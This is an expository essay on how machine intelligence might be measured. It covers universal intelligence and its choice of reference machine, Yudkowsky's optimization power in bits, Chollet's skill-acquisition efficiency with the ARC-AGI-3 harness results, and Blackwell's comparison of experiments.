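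Leike and Hutter consider a standard that needs no weights and that some agents fail. It requires that in every computable environment, the agent's performance should on average approach the best still possible from its current position. AIXI fails because it explores too little, while BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed with an extra exploration component, passes. But an agent can meet the standard by walking into a trap, since the best performance possible there may be very poor. BayesExp also has to try actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. And because the standard is pass or fail, it would not rank two agents that both pass.

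Giving every environment the same weight works no better, for a reason that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 as the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a player may open two of three boxes, each of which holds either a dollar or nothing. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. If all eight have equal weight, every strategy wins an average of one dollar, because the contents of one box give no information about the others. As Hibbard explains, the theorem assumes that the searcher never repeats an action. If full boxes refilled and the player could reopen them, a strategy of returning to a full box and moving on from an empty one would win an average of $1.25.

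Hibbard carried the result over to measures of intelligence. He considered environments that have a limited number of internal states and never return to a state they have left, and gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because each environment is matched by another that differs only in the reward it gives at one particular point. The agent reaches that point in both after the same experiences, so it cannot favor the one with the higher reward. Hibbard argues that the physical universe fits this description, since it appears to be finite and irreversible processes keep it from ever repeating a state.

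The tie occurs because in a typical world of this kind the past doesn't help an agent predict the future. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past. This partly answers Dominitz and Manski, who reject Occam's razor as a foundation for the weights, because any measure that gives credit for learning has to favour orderly worlds somehow. But it doesn't justify favouring short programs in particular. Hibbard points out that a preference for short programs makes sense when the programs are possible explanations of some data. In universal intelligence the programs are environments that test the agent, and one could argue that the longer ones, which are harder, should count for more.

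### Skill at failing

Legg and Hutter's rewards run from 0 to 1. Alexander and Hutter let them run from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward, and define for each agent a "dual" that acts as the original would if the sign of every reward were reversed. If a capable learner has two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives −1, it tries both and stays with the first. Its dual also tries both and, with exactly as much skill, stays with the second.

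Environments have duals too, with every reward reversed in sign. An agent's dual earns in the dual environment the negative of what the agent earns in the original. If the reference machine gives each environment the same complexity as its dual, the two get equal weight, so the universal intelligence of an agent's dual is the negative of the agent's own. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual and therefore scores 0. Without this symmetry the result can fail. For instance, a tester could give a large enough weight to an environment that gives every agent a reward of 1 that no agent would have a negative score.

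To make a machine symmetric, Alexander and Hutter use the trick from Legg and Veness's test, in which the start of each program fixes the sign of its rewards. They present symmetry as one property that a good reference machine should have, and it excludes some odd choices. But their construction works on any machine, including Hibbard's chess machine, where chess would still count for nearly everything. It would give a weight of a quarter each to chess and to chess in which losing is rewarded. A program that always plays to win would score close to 0, while one that worked out from the rewards whether to win or lose would score about a half.

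Counting skill at failing as negative intelligence makes sense if the score measures performance. Alexander and Hutter also offer the score's absolute value, ignoring the minus sign, as an equally valid measure. They compare the dual to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false IQ test. That is as hard as getting every question right, and we might assume the person did it on purpose. They note that the absolute value fits better with Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

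Taking the absolute value corrects the score only for agents that consistently want the exact opposite of what the tester rewards. An agent could instead toss a coin at the start and then pursue either reward or punishment with all its ability. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that a mixture of agents scores the average of their scores, so on a symmetric machine this agent gets 0. The absolute value is also 0, the same as for an agent that ignores its rewards.

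### Looking for a natural machine

Defenders of universal intelligence can reply that nobody would use Hibbard's machine or a dogmatic one, and that the measure needs only a natural machine. Legg and Hutter suggest choosing a simple machine, with few states and symbols. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find the natural machines mathematically. He supposed that machines imitate one another at random, with short translators more likely than long ones, and looked for a stable long-run distribution over machines. Leike and Hutter call his attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no such distribution exists.

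One could instead require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one, but Leike and Hutter observe that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The requirement may also fail to exclude dogmatic machines. If a machine's dogma holds as long as following the rule is expected to yield more than 0.01, ordinary programs are only about 7 bits longer on it. The length of the translator in the other direction depends on the complexity of the rule, so it can be short for a simple rule such as "do nothing".

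Much of the recent literature accepts the choice of machine and tries to make it harmless. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses complexity to set an agent's starting beliefs, acknowledges that this replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because they expect others to. People could still write programs in their own languages, and a translator would count as part of their prior knowledge. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proposes that any class of well-behaved machines must not give arbitrary weights to other machines.

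Agreeing on one machine would let two laboratories get the same number for the same agent. For prediction, that may be all anyone needs. For ranking agents, it would settle the dispute only by convention, without making the agreed machine's ranking more correct than another's. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Peter Sunehag and Hutter consider one machine better than another if it makes programs of high utility shorter. But utility depends on what someone wants, so this criterion requires choosing a goal, which the universal measure was supposed to avoid.

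### Weights taken from the world

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel prefers to make the choice of weighting explicit. He introduced "pragmatic general intelligence" in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) to describe people and practical AI systems, which have some general ability but specialise in particular environments and goals. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) defines it as an agent's expected performance on goals drawn from one probability distribution in environments drawn from another, over whatever length of time is natural for each goal. A second version, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", also accounts for how much computation the agent uses. Legg and Hutter make the goal part of the environment, but Goertzel gives goals and environments separate distributions, so a tester has to state both.

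*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) uses self-driving cars to show why one might give more weight to environments like our own. You would not want to ride in a car operated by AIXI, which would start out knowing nothing about roads. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but on Earth it has the advantage of what it already knows. Hibbard proposes a compromise between this weighting and a universal measure. He would write environments as programs in an ordinary programming language, with numerical variables and limits on length, because such programs tend to behave a little more like the physical world.

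How often an agent will meet a given environment is a question of fact. A is the better purchase for a buyer who expects to spend 60 per cent of the time on mazes, and B is better for one who expects to spend 30 per cent. Because the facts will differ from one buyer to the next, the measure gives a separate ranking for each buyer. The distribution over goals is harder to settle. A survey could establish how many people getting divorced want a quick settlement and how many want the house, but the combined score also depends on how much one person's quick settlement should count against another's house, which a survey could not establish.

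Training a system under one set of weights and relying on it under another is also risky. Li and Teng prove that a predictor can be nearly ideal on average and still do badly in an environment with a small weight. In the worst case, with universal weights, its extra error can double with each additional bit of the environment's complexity. If new weights make no environment more than *C* times as important as it was in training, the guaranteed limit on the extra average error grows roughly in proportion to *C*. Li and Teng propose giving important but rare tasks more weight during training, which requires someone to decide first which tasks are important.

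### Removing the interpreter

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, attributes the problem to the separation of the agent from its world. He distinguishes a mind, an interpreter that runs it (the universal machine), and the reality in which it pursues its goals. AIXI is the best mind for a particular interpreter. When the tester uses a different interpreter, AIXI in effect lives in one reality while another determines whether it succeeds. Bennett proposes making the mind part of reality, as a brain is, so that the universe is the only interpreter.

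In Bennett's version, the agent looks for the "weakest" model that fits its experience, rather than the shortest. The weakest model is the one it could use to complete the most tasks. Suppose someone has opened three doors by pushing them. "Push" fits all three. "Push, and if that fails, pull" also fits and takes longer to write down, but it opens more doors. Bennett reports a proof that, in his setting, choosing the weakest model is necessary and sufficient for the best performance. He also reports experiments in which this did substantially better than choosing the shortest.

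If one model completes every task that another does and more, it is better however one weights the tasks. In most pairs, though, each model will complete some tasks that the other can't. Counting tasks then gives them all equal weight, and the count depends on where one task ends and the next begins. If an agent's machinery distinguished twenty kinds of door and one kind of auction, the agent would presumably be better off, by this count, with a model that was good at doors. Bennett can reply that the agent's physical machinery separates the tasks, so no tester has to. That may be enough to say which of two models is better for one agent, but to compare two agents with different bodies, somebody would still have to draw up a common list of tasks. The standard of success also comes from the body, because Bennett assumes that primitive urges such as hunger ultimately determine which of an agent's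 decisions were good enough.

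## Optimization power measured in bits

Universal intelligence depends on how a tester weights environments. *Optimization*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), proposes a measure that needs no list of environments and judges an agent by its own preferences. Yudkowsky observes that good outcomes are rare. Nearly every arrangement of the atoms in a Toyota Corolla would be useless to a driver, and randomly shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would almost always leave the car hot. To measure how rare an agent's success is, he ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that happened, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction. The result is the agent's optimization power in bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction, so a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20.

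Suppose a theatre has ten stage lights, each either on or off, which makes 1,024 possible settings. The director ranks all of them without ties, and the lighting operator produces her fourth favourite. Four of the 1,024 settings, including this one, are at least as good, which is one in 256, so the operator scores 8 bits. On average, someone flipping switches at random would do as well once in 256 tries and would score about 1.4 bits.

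This seems to avoid the problem of comparing utilities, because rescaling them doesn't change the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good. We could then compare the operator's 8 bits with a chess player's or a drug designer's, even though each has a different goal.

### An ordering for every outcome

The show's choreographer ranks the settings in exactly the reverse of the director's order. By his ranking, 1,021 of the 1,024 settings are at least as good as the one on stage, which therefore scores about 0.004 bits. A critic might rank the same setting first, which would give it 10 bits, the highest score possible here. Every setting, even one produced by flipping switches at random, comes first in some ordering and so counts as perfectly optimized under it. Averaging over all possible orderings doesn't help, because every setting then scores the same 1.4 bits, much as every agent got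 the same score when Hibbard weighted all environments equally.

The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in the first comment on Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that unless we narrow down the possible preferences, we might explain any behaviour as the optimization of some preferences, though he found it interesting that this causes little trouble in practice. The score is informative only if the ordering comes from evidence other than the outcome, such as a ranking the director wrote down before the show.

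Yudkowsky's answer relies on the length of descriptions. In a second post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he imagines a coin that gives a random-looking string in 30 tosses, and asks how one could know that no mind wanted exactly that string. Describing that wish would take as many bits as recording the tosses, so assuming it exists saves nothing. A wish is worth assuming when a short description of it predicts many outcomes. Naming the director's four favourite settings takes about 35 bits. If the operator picks one of the four every night, knowing this saves 8 bits a night, so by the fifth night the total saving exceeds the length of the description. Inferring preferences from behaviour is also difficult because an agent that misses a target may never have wanted it.

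A high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. One reader pointed out that if any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against optimization, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

### What would have happened anyway

The score also depends on how one counts the outcomes. If the list included every way of breaking the laws of physics, almost anything that preferred the laws to hold would look like a superb optimizer. This example comes from the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of attempts to make Yudkowsky's idea precise. The review uses a default distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Optimization power is then the negative logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one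 achieved. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by describing the score as how surprising an outcome would be if there were no optimizers around. The default distribution also works when there are infinitely many outcomes and counting them is impossible.

The choice of default can affect the score more than the agent's actions do. Suppose a robot tidies a room, doing the same work in each of three cases. If "tidy" and "untidy" count as two equally weighted outcomes, the robot scores 1 bit. If its owner thinks the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without the robot, it scores 11 bits. If she has a housemate who would have tidied up half the time, the robot scores 1 bit again.

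One participant objected that this makes optimization power partly a fact about the observer. Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but saying how much harder requires the right default probabilities, and finding those is most of what the measure was meant to do. Another replied that a controlled experiment can supply the default. One could prepare the same messy room twice, put the robot in it only the second time, and record what happens. This works for rooms, though someone still has to decide whether the housemate is there for the first run, but it doesn't work for a war or a new drug, where there is no second run. Taking the default from a simplicity weighting like Legg and Hutter's would avoid these decisions, but the scores would then depend on the reference machine.

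### Easy targets and costly searches

Shane Legg, who had published the universal intelligence measure with Hutter the year before, objected to Yudkowsky's measure for a different reason. A tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no structure. For example, a safe with a six-digit code has one right answer in a million, and so does a dial numbered from one to a million when the goal is the lowest number. Opening the safe and turning the dial to one both score about 20 bits. Extending the dial to a billion would add another 10 bits without making the task harder. Legg concluded that a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could get very high scores without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense.

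Another reader suggested transforming the hard space into the terms of the easy one to make the targets comparable. Legg agreed that this is always possible. One can sort the outcomes by desirability and take the first, but doing the sorting already solves the problem.

Yudkowsky replied that people were confusing the difficulty of a problem with the optimization power exerted in solving it, and both with the intelligence used. How easy a problem seems depends on the observer. A program had recently solved checkers, meaning that its play from the standard starting position was provably correct. Yudkowsky argued that if easily solved problems needed no optimization, checkers would now need none, because a computer can play it as mechanically as water runs downhill. He meant this as an absurd consequence of the objection, but some readers took it as his own view.

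Yudkowsky made a similar argument about what people find impressive. A solution that comes to a person without effort seems hardly worth crediting, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never find it. He thought this was one reason people said AI had made no progress, because they measured machines against what is obvious to a human. Likewise, Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but the program still had to search in every game. Yudkowsky held that it was fair to compare Deep Blue with Kasparov, who also had to work for each win, and the programmers with something like natural selection, which built Kasparov's brain.

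With this distinction, optimization power still works as a measure of results. But most of Legg's point about minds still holds. Yudkowsky had introduced the measure as a way "to quantify the power of a mind", yet a mind that opens the safe by insight gets the same 20 bits as a machine that turns a dial.

The measure also ignores how much time and resources the search uses. Tim Tyler, another commenter, observed that if these aren't counted, the best algorithm is usually to try everything. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), someone answered that they are already counted implicitly, because a system that spends all its time calculating never achieves anything. That is true when there is a deadline, but without one an exhaustive search eventually gets a perfect score.

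Yudkowsky therefore distinguished optimization power from intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". One reader had objected that if intelligence meant the ability to shape the world, amputating a man's limbs would make him stupid. Yudkowsky answered that the man loses power, but if he can still shape the world as he wishes, he must be very intelligent. By the same reasoning, evolution is stupid by human standards because it uses vastly more time and material than engineers do, even though nobody in 2008 could build a butterfly. He also rejected a proposal to measure an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, because those are resources the system uses.

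Yudkowsky suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimization power by the resources used. This gives strange results because bits grow with the logarithm of the number of tries. Someone who keeps the best of a thousand random draws from a very large space will average about 11 bits, and someone who keeps the best of a million will average about 21. Per draw, the second searcher looks about 500 times less intelligent, although both use the same method. Dividing by resources also requires a common unit for different kinds, such as time, memory and steel. As an alternative, he mentioned measuring how much prior thinking it would take to achieve the same result with equal or fewer resources, but he gave no method for calculating this.

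The term "cross-domain" excludes a beaver, which is good at building dams and little else, and Deep Blue, which plays only chess. But it also brings back the problem of weighting, because someone has to decide how much each domain counts.

### Bringing in how much the agent cares

A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The spouse gave a quick settlement 10, a slow one 6 and a trial 0, so two of the three outcomes are at least as good as the slow settlement. If all three are equally likely by default, the slow settlement scores about 0.6 bits. It would score the same if the spouse had rated it 9 or 1. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes this as a fault, since achieving the second-best outcome should count for more when it is almost as good as the best.

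The review's fix is to measure each utility from the worst outcome, then find what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. For the quick settlement the share is 10/16, which gives 0.68 bits, and rescaling the spouse's utilities doesn't change this. But a trial, as the worst outcome, contributes nothing to the total, so the slow settlement's share is 16/16 and it scores 0 bits. It would also score 0 if its utility were 9 or 1, so with three outcomes the fix doesn't solve the problem that motivated it.

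The review also rejects the variant because it is sensitive to the worst outcome. Adding an imaginary outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening changes the scores of both settlements. According to the review, scores sink towards zero as the imaginary outcome gets worse. But under the formula as the review states it, the quick settlement's score rises to 1.58 bits, almost exactly what the ranking alone would give. Either way, the variant is defective, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

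John Wentworth's variant, which the review also examines, turns utilities into probabilities by assigning each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility then minimizes the average length of a description of what happens, in a code designed for those probabilities. The difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utility. On the spouse's scale of 10, 6 and 0, a guaranteed quick settlement beats a guaranteed slow one by 4 bits, but on the equivalent scale of 120, 112 and 100, it wins by 8. The variant reflects strength of preference, but the number of bits depends on an arbitrary unit of utility.

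The unit matters in the same way in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), where optimizing power is a setting the theorist chooses rather than a score. At a power of 0, a "Boltzmann optimizer" leaves the default distribution over four states unchanged. At 1, the two best states become more likely and the other two less likely. At 10, only the best state becomes more likely. The shift depends exponentially on value, so doubling every value has the same effect as doubling the power.

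Optimization is harder to measure without utilities when luck affects the outcome. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of ten million to one has achieved an outcome that measures about 23 bits, even though buying the ticket was foolish. For such cases, Yudkowsky proposed scoring the plan instead of the outcome, by how few possible plans have equal or greater expected utility. Buying the ticket then scores badly, because many plans are at least as good. However, the judge has to supply the probabilities, and Yudkowsky noted that a judge who knows less than the agent will underestimate it. An agent that keeps doing better on average than the judge predicted would be a sign of this.

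A bare ranking also gives no way to add up results over time, as *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains. If the lighting operator produces the director's second favourite setting one night and her 900th the next, the judge can report the worst rank or the median but not a total, and must also decide which to report.

Even a variant without these defects might not put agents with different goals on one scale. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a participant imagined two agents that differ only in their tasks, one easy and the other impossibly hard. The agent with the easy task is better if the measure scores results, but the two are equal if it scores ability. The participant recommended comparing only agents with the same utility function. Another participant thought the agent with the easy goal would probably score higher, and accepted that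 such comparisons can be unfair.

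## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Dividing achievement by resources, as Yudkowsky suggests, requires a common unit for the resources. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, considers one resource, information, and asks how much of it a system needs to become good at something. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks".

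Chollet doesn't score skill itself because a developer can raise it by writing knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by giving the program more practice. He imagines a large table that stores situations from a video game with a good move for each. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar one and makes the same move. With enough stored situations it would play well, but it would still play badly in any situation unlike those in the table. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, learned from 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of the public getting to play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

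A person who plays chess well must have learned the game using a general ability to learn, which would have worked on other things too. Chollet thinks people wrongly make the same inference about machines, which can reach the same skill in a different way. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he would not call a successful lookup table intelligent.

### The terms of the measure

Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the "skill program" it produces, which is the system's ability at one task, fixed at one moment. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an IQ test and writes the solution as code, the intelligence is in the engineer, who could have solved other puzzles, and not in the code.

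The measure uses complexity in Legg and Hutter's sense. Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well enough is 1,000 bits long.

A learner's priors are the fraction of that solution it has before practice. If someone with a copy of the untrained learner would need only 800 more bits to write the good program, the learner's priors are 0.2. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the game hardly counts.

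Experience is the relevant new information that practice supplies. At each step, Chollet works out how much an ideal learner in the same position could have learned about the solution, then adds up these amounts and divides by 1,000. Information that the learner failed to absorb counts again when it is repeated, but further practice adds nothing once the learner has understood.

Generalization difficulty measures how far the test departs from the practice. It is the share of a program that does well on the test that is still missing when one already has the untrained learner and the shortest program that handles the practice perfectly. In one of Chollet's examples, the practice is two points on a line, −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". A program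 that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, although it is longer. If the shortest rule had passed the test, the difficulty would be zero, and the task would add nothing to the learner's score.

The scope is the set of tasks that the tester averages over. For each task *T* in it, the tester sets a level of skill θ that counts as solving the task and a value ω for reaching that level. The intelligence of a system is then the average, over the tasks in scope, of

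ω · θ · Σ *p*(*C*) · difficulty / (priors + experience),

where the sum runs over the courses of practice *C* that bring the system to the required level, each multiplied by its probability *p*(*C*). A learner that succeeds only some of the time therefore loses marks.

Two learners might end up playing the card game equally well, though one learns what it needs in the first ten steps of a course and the other needs all 100. The measure counts only the steps each learner needed. Suppose both start with priors of 0.2, and the difficulty is 0.6. If the fast learner's experience comes to 0.2, its ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. If the slow learner's experience comes to 1.0, because it had to receive much of the same information several times, its ratio is 0.6 divided by 1.2, or 0.5. On this task the fast learner counts as three times as intelligent, even though both play equally well.

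Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute universal intelligence. For practical comparisons, Chollet recommends choosing systems that can learn the same tasks, start with similar knowledge and can reach the same fixed level of skill. The system that reaches that level with the least practice is the most intelligent.

### What the correction leaves in place

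The measure corrects for head starts on any task, so a laboratory that can afford a thousand times more training data gets no credit for using it.

Each task still has a scoring function, which is a success criterion like any other. A system could learn quickly when scored on winning at chess and slowly when scored on predicting human moves. Chollet also assumes that the learner is trying to produce high-scoring programs, and says he doesn't attempt to model why. A quick learner with a different goal gets a low score, as it does under universal intelligence. Some goal seems unavoidable because, as Ma and Narayanan point out, learning from experience requires a way to tell good states from bad ones as well as a way to reach the good ones.

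The value ω has to make skill at cards comparable with skill at auctions, which again assumes that the two are commensurable. Chollet calls these values subjective. He says that someone measuring human-like intelligence would put a high value on tasks that matter to people and none on the rest.

Chollet thinks this human standard is necessary, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a single scale for all agents. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. A test that included only the first task would make human minds look more general than they are. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and throwing, so fitness is a useful idea, but no amount of it would help anyone on the surface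 of Venus. He concludes that a measure needs a stated scope, and that the tasks relevant to humans are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present. This position is coherent, but it makes the measure of intelligence depend on a set of tasks that people chose.

The tester also chooses which resource to measure efficiency by. Chollet uses information and mentions computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives. If games are scarce, a learner that needs ten games and a month of computing is more efficient than one that needs a thousand games and an hour, but if time is scarce it is less efficient. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to efficiency in acquiring skills, while accepting that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence.

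### Puzzles, and games without instructions

Chollet built a test to go with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people may be born with, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. The score is the share of puzzles solved, which doesn't measure efficiency directly. Chollet instead tried to limit everyone's practice by giving few examples and holding some puzzles back.

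Developers seem to have got round this. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces the third version of the test, the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Chollet, says it believes recent models trained on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own colour codes, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to its score.

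The new version consists of games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and has at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or what the player should aim for. The foundation had planned this from the start, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report on the previous year's competition, lists "goal acquisition" among the abilities the games would require. The model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

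*ARC-AGI-3* describes the ability under test as "goal-setting", which involves identifying interesting or desirable future states without instructions. But a level ends only when the player meets the designer's win condition, and a player gets no credit for reaching a different state they find more interesting. The games therefore test whether a player can infer someone else's goal from clues, much as a candidate asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 has to guess that the examiner wants 10, even though another rule could give 58.

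People are well placed to make such guesses, partly because the foundation selected the games that way. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game. The foundation considered a game only if at least two of them solved it independently, and otherwise sent it back to its developer, sometimes because the mechanics were unclear. The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that some people solved each one. The foundation paid testers $5 for each game they solved, and a few rushed, giving up on hard games to try more of the easy ones. The foundation thought they had misunderstood the incentives and excluded their sessions, but skipping hard games may have been a sensible way to earn the bonus.

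The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number a good human tester took. The scorer divides the human's number by the player's and squares the result, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for that level, and one who takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15 for the first level, 2/15 for the second and so on.

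The choice to square the ratio can decide which player scores higher. Suppose one player finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human throughout, while another matches the human on three levels and then gets stuck. With squaring, the first player scores 25 per cent and the second 40, but without it the first would score 50 and the second still 40. The foundation squared the ratio to separate near-human play more sharply from wasteful play, which is reasonable, but someone who mainly wanted the games finished would prefer the first player.

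### One model, two scores

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, software that shows it the grid, controls how much of the past it can see, and passes its moves back to the game. At the launch in March 2026, the foundation refused to use any specially prepared harness for official scores. It argued that people solve the games at its testing centre without outside help, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to do the same. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent.

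The foundation had evidence for its caution. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested these on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent in one game but left it at 0.0 in another. As an extreme case, the foundation released a harness that replays recorded human moves, to show that it scores 100 per cent on all the public games. In Chollet's terms, such a harness consists entirely of prior knowledge.

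Some equipment is more like memory, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model had to work out the game again each turn, with only brief notes to help. OpenAI changed the set-up to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it, as its own products do. With these changes, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent.

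OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize found the same effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on games that were not public, Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the "Standard" harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its best score was 99.9 per cent with the "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves its reasoning and summarises long histories, and that run cost less.

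In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed it. In the adapter it stayed between 96.7 and 99.9. The technology site TNW noticed that Astra did far better in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also corrects the site's own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where the matching figure for Astra is 62.7.

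Both scores depend on a harness, so 62.7 can't be read as the model's own ability, with the other 37 points coming from the harness. The Standard harness withholds something Astra learned to rely on. A person tested under the same conditions would have to forget their thoughts after each move, except for what they had written down. But if every company may bring its own harness, a test of models becomes partly a test of harness design. ARC Prize now reports both scores and treats them as answers to different questions: how models compare through the same plain interface, and how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it.

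A useful check is whether the equipment helps on games its builders have never seen. The Duke harness failed this check on at least one game. The adapter seems to pass, since it contains general features for managing memory and the games were not public. Some other high scores have not been checked this way. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16 per cent, scores 99.95 per cent with Strands Agents' own harness. If that result held up on unseen games, Opus 5 would be level with Astra instead of about 32 points behind.

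With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. By the foundation's measure, it learned the games more efficiently than people do. It is harder to say whether Astra is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because counting actions captures only the experience a player gains inside the game. His formula also gives less credit to players who knew more beforehand, and he advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. Nobody has measured Astra's priors, but a model trained on a large part of what people have written presumably starts with many, even if the games avoid words and familiar symbols. The human testers also brought a lifetime of experience, so the comparison may be unfair to Astra too.

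The result also depends on counting actions rather than money. The foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus the $5 bonus for each one they solved. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games.

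## Comparisons that hold for many goals at once

Whether Astra or a human tester plays ARC-AGI-3's games more efficiently depends on whether one counts actions or dollars. Some comparisons don't depend on choices like that. A clean street map is at least as useful as a copy with coffee spilled over the middle, whether the visitor wants the museum, the station or a dentist. Anyone with the clean map could spill coffee on it, so its owner can do everything the owner of the stained copy can do. This reasoning lets us rank sources of information without knowing what anyone wants them for, but it leaves many pairs unranked.

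### Tests that are better for everyone

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, made the idea precise. An experiment here is any procedure whose result depends, perhaps only probabilistically, on an unknown state of the world. In a medical test, for example, the state is the patient's health. A decision maker sees the result, chooses an action, and suffers a loss that depends only on the action and the state. Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, Blackwell called experiment X more informative than experiment Y if, in every such decision problem, someone with X can achieve any expected losses that someone with Y can achieve.

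Suppose a blood test detects 90 per cent of cases of a disease and gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of healthy people, while a urine test detects 74 per cent and gives a false alarm for 26 per cent. If a doctor reversed one blood test result in five at random, the blood test would detect 74 per cent of cases (four-fifths of 90 plus one-fifth of 10) and give a false alarm for 26 per cent of healthy people. The urine test is therefore statistically equivalent to the blood test with random errors added. This makes the blood test at least as good for anyone choosing between them, however much each kind of mistake matters to them.

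A noisy copy of an experiment can't be better than the original. Conversely, by Blackwell's theorem, if one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision maker, the other must be a noisy copy of it. In 1951 Blackwell proved this only for two possible states, such as ill and healthy. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with extending it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and removed the finite-outcome restriction.

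A proof in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) uses a game in which a challenger looks for a decision problem where the urine test does better than the blood test, and a defender chooses a way to scramble the blood test's results. If the blood test is at least as good for everyone, the defender has a reply to every problem, though perhaps a different one each time. A standard result about such games then guarantees a single scrambling that works against all the problems. This scrambling has to reproduce the urine test exactly. If it gave some result more often than the urine test does to, say, healthy people, the challenger could win by picking a problem that penalises only that result in healthy people.

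Blackwell's ranking can place one source of information above another for every decision problem he considers because the loss in those problems depends only on the action and the state. No such problem can penalize a doctor for having used the blood test, whereas Leike and Hutter could construct an environment that rewards only one agent's exact behaviour.

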